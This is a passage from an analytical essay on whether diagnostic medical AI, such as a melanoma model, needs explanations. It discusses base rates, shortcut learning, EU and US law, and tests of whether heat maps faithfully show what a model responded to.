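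*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) instead questions whether confidence in a system's reliability amounts to trust at all. Trusting a person usually involves some belief about their motives, and a model has no motives. Shen agrees that models lack motives and treats them as tools. A dermatologist deciding whether to remove a mole needs to know when to rely on the model, but doesn't need to decide whether to call that trust.

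### Is a model like a drug?

Much of the argument relies on the comparison with drugs, which critics dispute on several grounds. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can become outdated. They imagine a model that has correctly learned that patients living near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. Five years after the factory closes, the model may still overestimate the severity of cancers in that neighbourhood, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery.

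Grote argues that drug trial results transfer more easily to ordinary practice than a diagnostic model's results do, provided that the trials included the relevant kinds of patients. Philosophers dispute how far this holds. A diagnostic model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use a different camera or label their data differently. One model for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes outperformed eye specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

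Developers can retrain a model to keep up with such changes, but then the model itself changes, which is another difference from drugs. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that retrain their copies separately can also get different diagnoses for similar patients. The newer version is not always better, since adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy. People who have learned when to rely on the old version may also perform worse until they get used to the new one.

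London could accept all of this. These cases show that a good result in one place and year does not guarantee good results elsewhere. That is a reason to test again, and London asks for varied test settings and continued audits. Explanations of individual outputs would help with only some of the problems. A heat map might show that a model was responding to a mark left by a new scanner. But in the Thai hospital, the lighting made images ungradable, and explaining the model's outputs would not have fixed that.

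Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the drug comparison for another reason. They think diagnostic models are more like X-ray machines than pills. Anyone can swallow a pill, but only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to recognise and control its failures. The X-ray comparison seems better, but the specialist has general knowledge of how the machine works and fails. The comparison therefore supports training doctors to use a model more than it supports explaining each output to them.

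Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive about the limits of trials. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically absurd, its developers can discard the model before anyone pays for a trial. Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between testing a model and explaining it.

### From average accuracy to one patient

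Suppose a melanoma model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of melanomas, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of harmless moles. Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients. At the first, a specialist clinic, 20% of patients have melanoma. At the second, which screens people with few symptoms, 2% do.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with melanoma | 200 | 20 |
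| Melanomas the model detects | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| All positive calls | 260 | 116 |
| **Positive calls that are right** | **69%** | **16%** |

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients at each clinic. But a patient whom it flags at the specialist clinic probably has melanoma, and a patient whom it flags at the screening clinic probably does not. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the chance that a positive call is right is

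0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

A positive result multiplies the odds of melanoma by nine, because the model flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 at the specialist clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 at the screening clinic.

If the two clinics receive the same photograph, the model gives the same output and the software draws the same heat map, because these depend only on the image and the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would leave out the fact that most affects how seriously to take the result, which is how often the patients flagged at that clinic have melanoma. The clinics can learn this by counting biopsy results. Among the first 20 patients the model flags, biopsies would find melanoma in about 14 at the specialist clinic and about three at the screening clinic. Counting missed melanomas would take much longer, since the screening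 clinic would have to follow 884 cleared patients to find two.

The real difference between the clinics could be larger or smaller, because sensitivity and specificity can differ too. A screening clinic may see earlier-stage melanomas, which are harder to recognise. The mix of patients can also shift within one clinic. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity's diagnosis with a rare disease leads many more people to see a doctor about it.

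Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. If a model is right about 95% of 900 patients with light skin and 45% of 100 patients with dark skin, its overall accuracy is still 90%. Grote compares this with drug trials, which measure an average effect but don't establish what is best for a particular patient. Hatherley adds that researchers could compare a doctor with a model across the whole population, within one community or among patients with one disease, and which is more reliable could depend on the group they chose. Reliabilism seems to imply that the dermatologist should defer to whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is.

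A reliabilist can reply that any probability for one patient comes from a group of similar patients, and that the same is true of a doctor's judgement. The remedy is to report accuracy for smaller groups, until they become too small to give a dependable figure. This is reasonable, but to choose the groups, someone must know which differences between patients affect the model's results.

According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues think that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single output, because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, where a highlighted patch could mean many things, while items in a health record have a clear meaning. A doctor might learn that the model treated a blood result as reassuring when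 the doctor finds it worrying, and so discount the output. This reply works if the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

### Grote's comparison

Grote compares post hoc explanation and reliabilism with a third response, interpretable design. Grote judges them by whether they help us find out if a model will work outside its training conditions and whether they help doctors make better decisions with it.

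| Response | Will the model work elsewhere? | Will doctors decide better with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | A heat map can expose a glaring shortcut, but it covers one image at a time. | It can draw a doctor's attention to something overlooked, but it may also confuse or overload the doctor. |
| Reliabilism | Its supporters ask for the right kinds of tests, but they set no standards for passing. | In London's version, the doctor's main role is to defer to the model. |
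| Interpretable design | Developers can build in medical knowledge and penalise the model for using irrelevant features. | Doctors can compare its reasoning with their own, but nobody has shown that this reduces errors. |

Grote considers interpretable design the most promising of the three but admits that it still needs evidence of clinical benefit. It also suits some tasks better than others. Radiologists know the signs of breast cancer on a mammogram well, so developers can build them into a model, but for many other diseases there is less knowledge to build in.

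A hospital could combine these approaches, and Durán and Jongsma partly agree. Their article presents reliabilism as an alternative to looking inside a model, but it also lists transparency as a kind of evidence for reliability and at one point calls it necessary. Véliz and colleagues noticed this tension. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that still nobody has to look inside the algorithm. They add that trust comes in degrees and that their list of evidence can grow, for example to include a model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

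### A shortcut that passes external validation

External validation catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. Grote cites models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by using text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model will probably fail where staff label and position X-rays differently. But if every hospital labels and positions them the same way, the shortcut still works and the model passes.

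Suppose dermatologists at every hospital draw ink marks beside the moles that worry them. Out of 1,000 moles, they mark 200, of which 120 are melanomas. The 800 unmarked moles include another 20 melanomas. A model that responds only to the ink will report melanoma for all 200 marked moles and no others. It will detect 120 of 140 melanomas (86% sensitivity) and clear 780 of 860 harmless moles (91% specificity), and every external validation will confirm those figures.

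Yet the output is useless to a dermatologist looking at a marked mole. The chance of melanoma is 60% both before and after the model runs, because 120 of the 200 marked moles are melanomas. A dermatologist who relied on the published accuracy would multiply the odds by about nine and conclude that the chance was 93%. The model also misses all 20 melanomas that the dermatologists overlooked, the ones they most needed help with. And if hospitals began to photograph moles before marking them, the model would detect no melanomas.

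Validation could reveal this model's reliance on ink if the team reported results separately for marked and unmarked moles. But a team can divide the test cases in many ways, and has no reason to choose this one unless someone suspects that the ink affects the output. A faithful explanation could raise that suspicion by showing that the output depends on the ink.

The ink example is compatible with reliabilism as a theory of when a belief is justified. The model is not reliable across the cases in which dermatologists would use it, so a reliabilist can say that they were never justified in believing it. But the example undermines the inference from a good record at many hospitals to a model's reliability, because all of those hospitals shared the custom that made this model look reliable. To know whether the record will hold in other conditions, someone has to find out what the model responds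 to, so a faithful account of its workings is part of the evidence for its reliability.

That account could go to the specialists who test the model, in technical terms, and no dermatologist would have to read it. But a specialist who found that the output depended on a purple patch beside the mole might have to ask a dermatologist what the patch was.

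## What does the law require people to be able to understand?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring diagnostic models to provide explanations. Some rules give patients a right to understand a decision, some require doctors or hospitals to understand the software they use, and others require only evidence that the software works.

### Decisions that software makes alone

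Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest that a law recognises.

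Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether these words create a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that they do.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed CK's finances, by automated means, as inadequate. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should also receive the formula, the value the agency had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data to which it assigned the same value.

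The CJEU held that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A "complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be enough.

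Even an inherently interpretable model may need some translation to meet this standard. A patient would probably learn little from the formula behind the 2HELPS2B seizure score. It would be more useful to tell them that the estimated risk was 27% and would have been 12% without the earlier seizure.

The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, so a hospital could not satisfy the Court by giving textbook reasons that the model never used. The Court added that a complex process does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. This could be a serious problem for black-box models if the only explanations patients can follow are rough approximations. The Court did not settle how accurate an approximation must be.

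Patients also find it hard to check whether an explanation is faithful. The Austrian court's expert wanted CK to see a list of scores from the months before and after CK's own, which would have shown whether the agency applied its stated rule consistently. But such a list may contain other people's data, and a formula may be a trade secret. The CJEU held that an organisation that objects on either ground must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A person entitled to an explanation they can understand may therefore need a regulator or court to verify it.

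### When a doctor reviews the diagnosis

A diagnosis generally falls outside Article 22 if a doctor examines the patient, considers the model's output along with other evidence, and makes the decision. The decision is then not "solely" automated, so the patient has no right under Article 15 to an account of the model's logic.

A doctor's signature alone does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender therefore cannot avoid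 the rules just by having an employee pass on the result.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a dermatologist who approved fifty discharges without opening a photograph. It is less clear whether it would apply to one who looked at every photograph but almost always agreed with the model. SCHUFA concerned contracts, and a dermatologist, unlike many lenders, has independent evidence to weigh against the score. Frequent agreement could mean that the dermatologist defers to the model, or that both are usually right.

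The GDPR therefore protects patients most when no doctor is involved. If a doctor makes the decision but cannot say why the model reached its output, these provisions give the patient no right to find out. The patient may still have a moral claim to contest the decision or give informed consent, but has to rely on other law to enforce it.

### What the AI Act expects of hospitals and doctors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, high-risk systems include software that is itself a medical device and needs assessment by an outside body. A melanoma model would normally qualify, because EU device law requires outside assessment of most software that informs a diagnosis.

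Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for its deployer, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.

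It is debatable whether a dermatologist can "interpret" an output without knowing the reasons for it. On a strict reading, the dermatologist must know what the model responded to in a given photograph, while on a looser reading it is enough to know that, say, 30% of lesions with this score turn out to be melanomas. The looser reading seems more likely, because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that not every system needs that ability.

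Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. They can ask the deployer for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes software that prioritises emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general. A patient whom a hospital ranked low for emergency care could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86, while the patient with the mole could not.

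The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. All the rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Hospitals originally had to ensure that staff using AI knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

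Articles 13 and 14 may never apply to the melanoma model. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could still add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's public health committee has since backed a largely unchanged version, as RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The proposal is not yet law and could still change.

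### Avoiding FDA review by explaining

In the United States, a developer can sometimes avoid FDA regulation by letting doctors see the basis for its software's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from certain instruments.
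2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, as opposed to a patient, with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and not to have them "rely primarily" on any of them.

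The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is guidance, so developers may meet the law in other ways. It made a small correction to a version from earlier that month, which had replaced guidance from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The FDA's main change in January was to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that used the same data to predict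 a heart problem within the next 24 hours would remain under FDA oversight.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, underlying data and validation results. The doctor should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag anything missing. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations and might over-rely on them.

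The FDA gives an example of software that fails because doctors cannot independently review the basis for its recommendations. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and tells doctors about its purpose, intended patients and overall performance. But doctors cannot see which items from the record it considered, how the validation cases were distributed across sites and groups of patients, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendations.

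This standard suits someone with medical training. A summary of the model's general method can be enough, and the doctor does not have to follow its calculations. The guidance mentions usability testing, which could show that doctors understand an explanation, but it describes no test of whether the key variables shown to the doctor are the ones the output depended on.

### Why a black-box imaging model can reach the market

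The melanoma model fails the first condition if it analyses a photograph of the mole. The FDA counts photographs taken for dermatology as medical images, and an ordinary photograph also counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose. One of the FDA's examples is software that measures how irregular a lesion's structure is and classifies the lesion as malignant or benign. This software is a device even if its measurement is easy to explain to a dermatologist.

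The dermatologist could instead type a description of the mole's size, colours and recent growth into software that lists possible diagnoses. The software might qualify for the exemption if the dermatologist could review the basis for the list. The FDA makes a similar distinction in radiology between software that works from a radiologist's written findings and software that analyses the image to produce them. The doctor could understand the same amount in both cases, so the distinction depends on the type of input.

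Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA considers whether it is safe and effective for its intended use, often by comparing it with a similar device already on sale. The developer may have to provide test results and labelling that describes the device's limits, but no statute requires a device to explain each output in order to be cleared. For example, the FDA authorised DermaSensor in 2024, although the device's display gives no reasons for its results.

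This arrangement makes some sense, because if doctors can check a recommendation for themselves, the FDA has less need to check the software first. But the exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, and in practice they may not check. Even software that the FDA does review may not have been tested in a clinical trial.

### Predictive tools in health records

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that come with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies record software, issued a final rule (ONC, 2024) that set new requirements for tools that support clinical decisions. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule requires developers to provide detailed information about any predictive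 tool they supply as part of certified software.

This information, often called a "model card", includes how the developer trained and tested the tool. The aim was to help clinicians judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software. A model card does not explain why a tool gave a particular patient a high score, but a doctor can use it to check whether the developer tested the tool on similar patients. Blackman and Veerapen's case for letting doctors use black boxes depends on doctors being able to check this.

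The agency, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed a rule that would "fully remove" the model card requirement, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Its reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. This lack is weak evidence against model cards, since developers had been required to provide them for less than a year when the proposal appeared in December 2025. Public comments closed in February 2026, and the agency still described the rule as a proposal in August. The requirement would end the day a final rule appeared, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

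### The melanoma model under both systems

Suppose the dermatologist examines the mole, sees that the model has classified it as melanoma, and decides to remove it. In the EU, an outside body must have assessed the model as a medical device. National medical law lets the patient ask about the operation, its risks and the alternatives, but the patient cannot use the GDPR to demand the model's logic, because the dermatologist made the decision. In the United States, the FDA must have authorised the model, and none of the federal rules above gives the patient a right to an explanation. The dermatologist would be entitled to a model card only if the model came with certified record software.

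Now suppose the model classes the mole as benign and the hospital discharges the patient without a dermatologist's review, as the NHS plans to do with DERM under UK law. An EU hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis to do this. The patient could then ask how the model used the photograph. The hospital could answer that a more irregular border would have led to a referral, if that was true of the model. A patient who had consented to the automated decision could also insist on human intervention, and so perhaps get the examination they wanted. In the United States, the developer would need FDA authorisation for this more independent use, with different evidence from that required for a model that assists a dermatologist. The patient would still have no right to an explanation under these federal rules.

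| Rule | Who must be able to understand what? | Does it cover the melanoma model? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The patient: how the model used their data to reach the result | Only if no doctor meaningfully makes the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital: how to interpret and use the output | From August 2028, unless the EU exempts medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The doctor: the model's abilities, limits and output | From August 2028, with the same caveat |
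| AI Act, Article 86 | The patient: the model's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Cures Act exemption | The doctor: the basis for a recommendation | No, because the model analyses an image |
| US health-record rule | The doctor: how the developer built and tested the tool | Only if it comes with certified record software |
| EU and US device law | Nobody has to understand individual outputs; the developer must provide evidence of safety and performance | Yes |

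At the end of 2026, therefore, only the last row applies to a dermatologist who uses a stand-alone melanoma model and makes the final decision. The law requires evidence about the model's performance but does not require anyone to tell the dermatologist why the model classified a particular mole as a melanoma.

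## What does it show when a model's explanation matches an expert's reasoning?

A dermatologist can compare a model's explanation with their own reasoning. If the heat map marks the same ragged border that worried the dermatologist, the model seems to have reached its output for a good reason. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) lists this check among the clinical reasons for having explanations. Doctors can compare a prediction with medical knowledge and notice when a model relies on something irrelevant.

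When a heat map highlights the border of a mole and a dermatologist would also have relied on the border, she might infer that it drove this output, that the model generally uses sound signs, or even that the mole is a melanoma. The heat map alone establishes none of these conclusions.

### Four combinations

In the table below, the dermatologist finds the mole's border suspicious, and someone has drawn an ink mark beside the mole.

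| | Aligned: the map marks the border | Unaligned: the map marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The border drove the output. The doctor can conclude that the model used a recognised sign on this mole, though it may have got the diagnosis wrong. | The map marks the ink, and the ink drove the output. The doctor should disregard the output unless someone can show that the marked feature has medical meaning. |
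| **Unfaithful** | Something other than the border drove the output. The doctor can conclude nothing about the model's reasons. | The map marks bare skin, but something else drove the output, perhaps the border. The doctor can conclude nothing about the model's reasons, and should not reject the model because of the map. |

Even a faithful, aligned map does not show that the output is right. A model can respond to the correct patch of lung and still give the wrong answer, just as a radiologist can examine that patch and misread it. When a faithful map marks an unfamiliar feature, that feature may be a shortcut, but it may also be a valid diagnostic sign unknown to doctors.

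The dermatologist needs only knowledge of moles to tell whether a map is aligned. Telling whether it is faithful takes an experiment on the model, because the dermatologist can't distinguish an unfaithful map of the border from a faithful one by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes that it describes the model's reasoning.

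A mismatch between a model's explanation and an expert's reasoning is ambiguous too. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) imagine two equally accurate models, a good one that responds to the relevant part of an image and a bad one that responds to something else. They also imagine a good heat map method, which correctly shows what a model responded to, and a bad method, which does not. A map that highlights the wrong place could come from the bad model with either method, or from the good model with the bad method. Their "nightmare scenario" is that people reject the good model because of a bad map. A match is also ambiguous, because the bad method can highlight the right place by accident with either model.

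The doctor avoids this problem when the model is its own explanation. Anyone who adds up a 2HELPS2B seizure score knows which items produced the total, so an item that seems medically wrong is a real fault in the model. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Some researchers treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to combine information from different words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights faithfully showed how the model reached its output.

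### How much should a match change the doctor's mind?

A match is evidence for a sound model only if sound models produce matches more often than unsound ones do. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Call a model sound if its outputs depend on medically valid signs, and suppose the dermatologist starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that the model is sound. Suppose also that the explanation matches the dermatologist's reasons for 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

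P(sound | match) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63/0.69 ≈ 91%.

In other words, out of 1,000 such models, 630 sound ones and 60 unsound ones would produce a match.

Now suppose the method that generates the explanations produces plausible reasons almost regardless of what the model does. Explanations of sound models still match the expert's reasoning 90% of the time, but explanations of unsound models match it 85% of the time. If 700 of 1,000 models are sound, 630 sound models and 255 unsound ones would produce a match, so a match raises the probability that a model is sound only from 70% to 71%.

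| | Explainer that depends on the model | Explainer that is plausible regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that match | 90% | 90% |
| Unsound models that match | 20% | 85% |
| **Chance of a sound model after a match** | **91%** | **71%** |
| **Chance of a sound model after a mismatch** | **23%** | **61%** |

With the first explainer, a mismatch is strong evidence that the model is unsound, because 240 of the 310 mismatches come from unsound models. With the second explainer, 70 of the 115 mismatches come from sound models, so a doctor who rejected every model with a mismatch would reject more sound models than unsound ones.

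The strength of the evidence from a match depends on how many times more often sound models produce one than unsound models do, not on how convincing it feels. That ratio is 4.5 for the first explainer and 1.06 for the second. A doctor usually doesn't know which kind of explainer the software uses. If both kinds seem equally likely, a match should raise the probability that the model is sound to 80%. It should also make the doctor slightly more suspicious of the explainer, because the second kind produces more matches, so the probability that the software uses that kind rises from 50% to 56%.

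The dermatologist's reasons also have to be independent of the map, so the dermatologist should write them down before seeing it. Otherwise, the dermatologist may find the mole's border suspicious because the map highlights it, and in that case would have agreed with the map wherever the highlight fell.

The patient's chance of having melanoma also depends on how accurate the model is and how common melanoma is at the clinic, so none of these percentages is that chance.

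### Heat maps that do not depend on the model

Some widely used methods behaved much like the second explainer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a heat map that shows what a network has learned should change greatly when those weights are replaced.

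Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM kept producing almost the same maps throughout the test. But Grad-CAM passed, as did the basic method of measuring how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid near the end of the network and highlights the parts that contributed most to the output.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which someone judging by eye could have taken for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues give the hypothetical medical example of a heat map that stays the same after researchers assign diagnoses to CT scans at random. Such a map could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

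These maps looked right because they mostly traced the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Another method, integrated gradients, multiplies a measure of the network's sensitivity by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised much of the network. The values behind the map had changed a good deal, with positive and negative values switching sign, but this wasn't noticeable by eye.

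A dark mole on pale skin has a strong edge, and dermatologists look closely at that edge. An edge detector would therefore produce an explanation that matches a dermatologist's reasoning for many moles, without using any information about the diagnostic model.

Developers can also make explanations plausible without meaning to deceive anyone. Adebayo and colleagues note that researchers often relied on visual appeal when they proposed new heat map methods. Choosing methods this way favours aligned maps, whether or not they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a program trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that the text describes the model.

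### Testing one map

A randomisation test can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a particular map is faithful. To check that, researchers usually hide parts of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when researchers remove the highlighted region, and sufficiency is how well the highlighted region alone preserves the output.

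Suppose a model gives the mole a 90% probability of melanoma. The probability falls to 88% when the border is hidden and to 15% when the ink is hidden. A map that highlights the border therefore has a comprehensiveness of only 2 percentage points, while a map that highlights the ink has a comprehensiveness of 75. The dermatologist cannot see this difference in the maps, but it can be measured by running the model two more times, once with each region hidden.

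Such tests can also mislead. If the border and the ink are each enough to produce a high probability, hiding either one barely changes the output, although the output depends on both. Heat map methods assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, that each part of the input contributes independently, but the border and the ink do not here. Hiding part of a mole also creates an image unlike any of the model's training images, so the output may change because of the blank patch rather than the missing border.

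Researchers seldom measure the quality of a model's explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a survey of 490 deep-learning radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

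Researchers more often compare heat maps with experts' markings. Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on chest X-rays showing ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others marked the same images to show how well people do. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heat map's brightest point, or the point a radiologist marked as most representative of the finding, fell inside the reference outline.

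Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on small or irregular findings. When measured by the overlap between whole regions instead, it beat the radiologists for two findings.

The model was excellent at telling whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have relied on something that accompanies such devices, or it may have responded to the devices themselves and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues suspect that coarse maps are part of the problem. Grad-CAM produced a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each square covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction.

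All of this measures alignment, so even a hit rate of 100% would not have shown that the maps were faithful.

### Heat maps at a new hospital

Newer work tests whether an output is at least more likely to be right when its map looks sensible. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two kinds of image model, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested the models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a sign that a given finding was wrong would have been useful.

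Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by how strongly its highlights concentrated on the chest:

*E* = (share of the highlighting that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills).

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 96% of the highlighting, *E* is 1.6. A map that highlights everything equally scores 1. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps typically scored about 1.6 at every site, whether or not the reported finding was there.

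Both models passed a version of the randomisation test, so their maps depended on what they had learned. But at the training hospital, the convolutional network's correct reports had higher map scores than its false alarms only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The model's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting a finding, was higher for correct reports 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the map score was higher for correct reports 62% of the time, but confidence was still the better guide.

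If the Hanoi hospitals had kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's reports, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps would have lowered it only to 50%. At the training hospital, choosing reports by their maps was slightly worse than keeping every report.

Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from the model's confidence, but adding the map score never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01. For the convolutional network, adding the score made the detector worse in Hanoi, because chest-centred maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the model reported at each place. A rule for reading the maps based on the training hospital's patients would therefore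 have been misleading in Hanoi.

For the convolutional network, there is a mathematical reason why a map adds so little. Its last step averages a grid of values and adds a constant. If *M* is the map before Grad-CAM discards its negative values, *n* the number of squares in the grid, *z* the model's score for a finding and *b* the constant, then

sum of *M* over all squares = *n*(*z* − *b*).

The map is therefore the score spread out over the image. It also shows where the evidence lies, but a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence too, usually in the chest. So a map can show the model's calculation accurately and highlight the right part of the body even when the diagnosis is wrong.

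A radiologist would check more strictly than this, because highlights on the chest can still be far from the finding. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. Some of the apparent false alarms at the training hospital were probably correct, because the labels there came from software that read old reports. But the Stanford and Hanoi labels came from panels of radiologists, and the maps did not improve error detection there either.

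A model still needs testing even when several methods are used to explain it. For the convolutional network, LIME's scores agreed only weakly with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP. If one method marks a lung mass and another marks the edge of the image, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises against picking the map that fits clinical intuition, because that would be confirmation bias. It recommends consulting validation data, reporting the disagreement to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and making the diagnosis without deferring to either map.

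### How many matches are enough?

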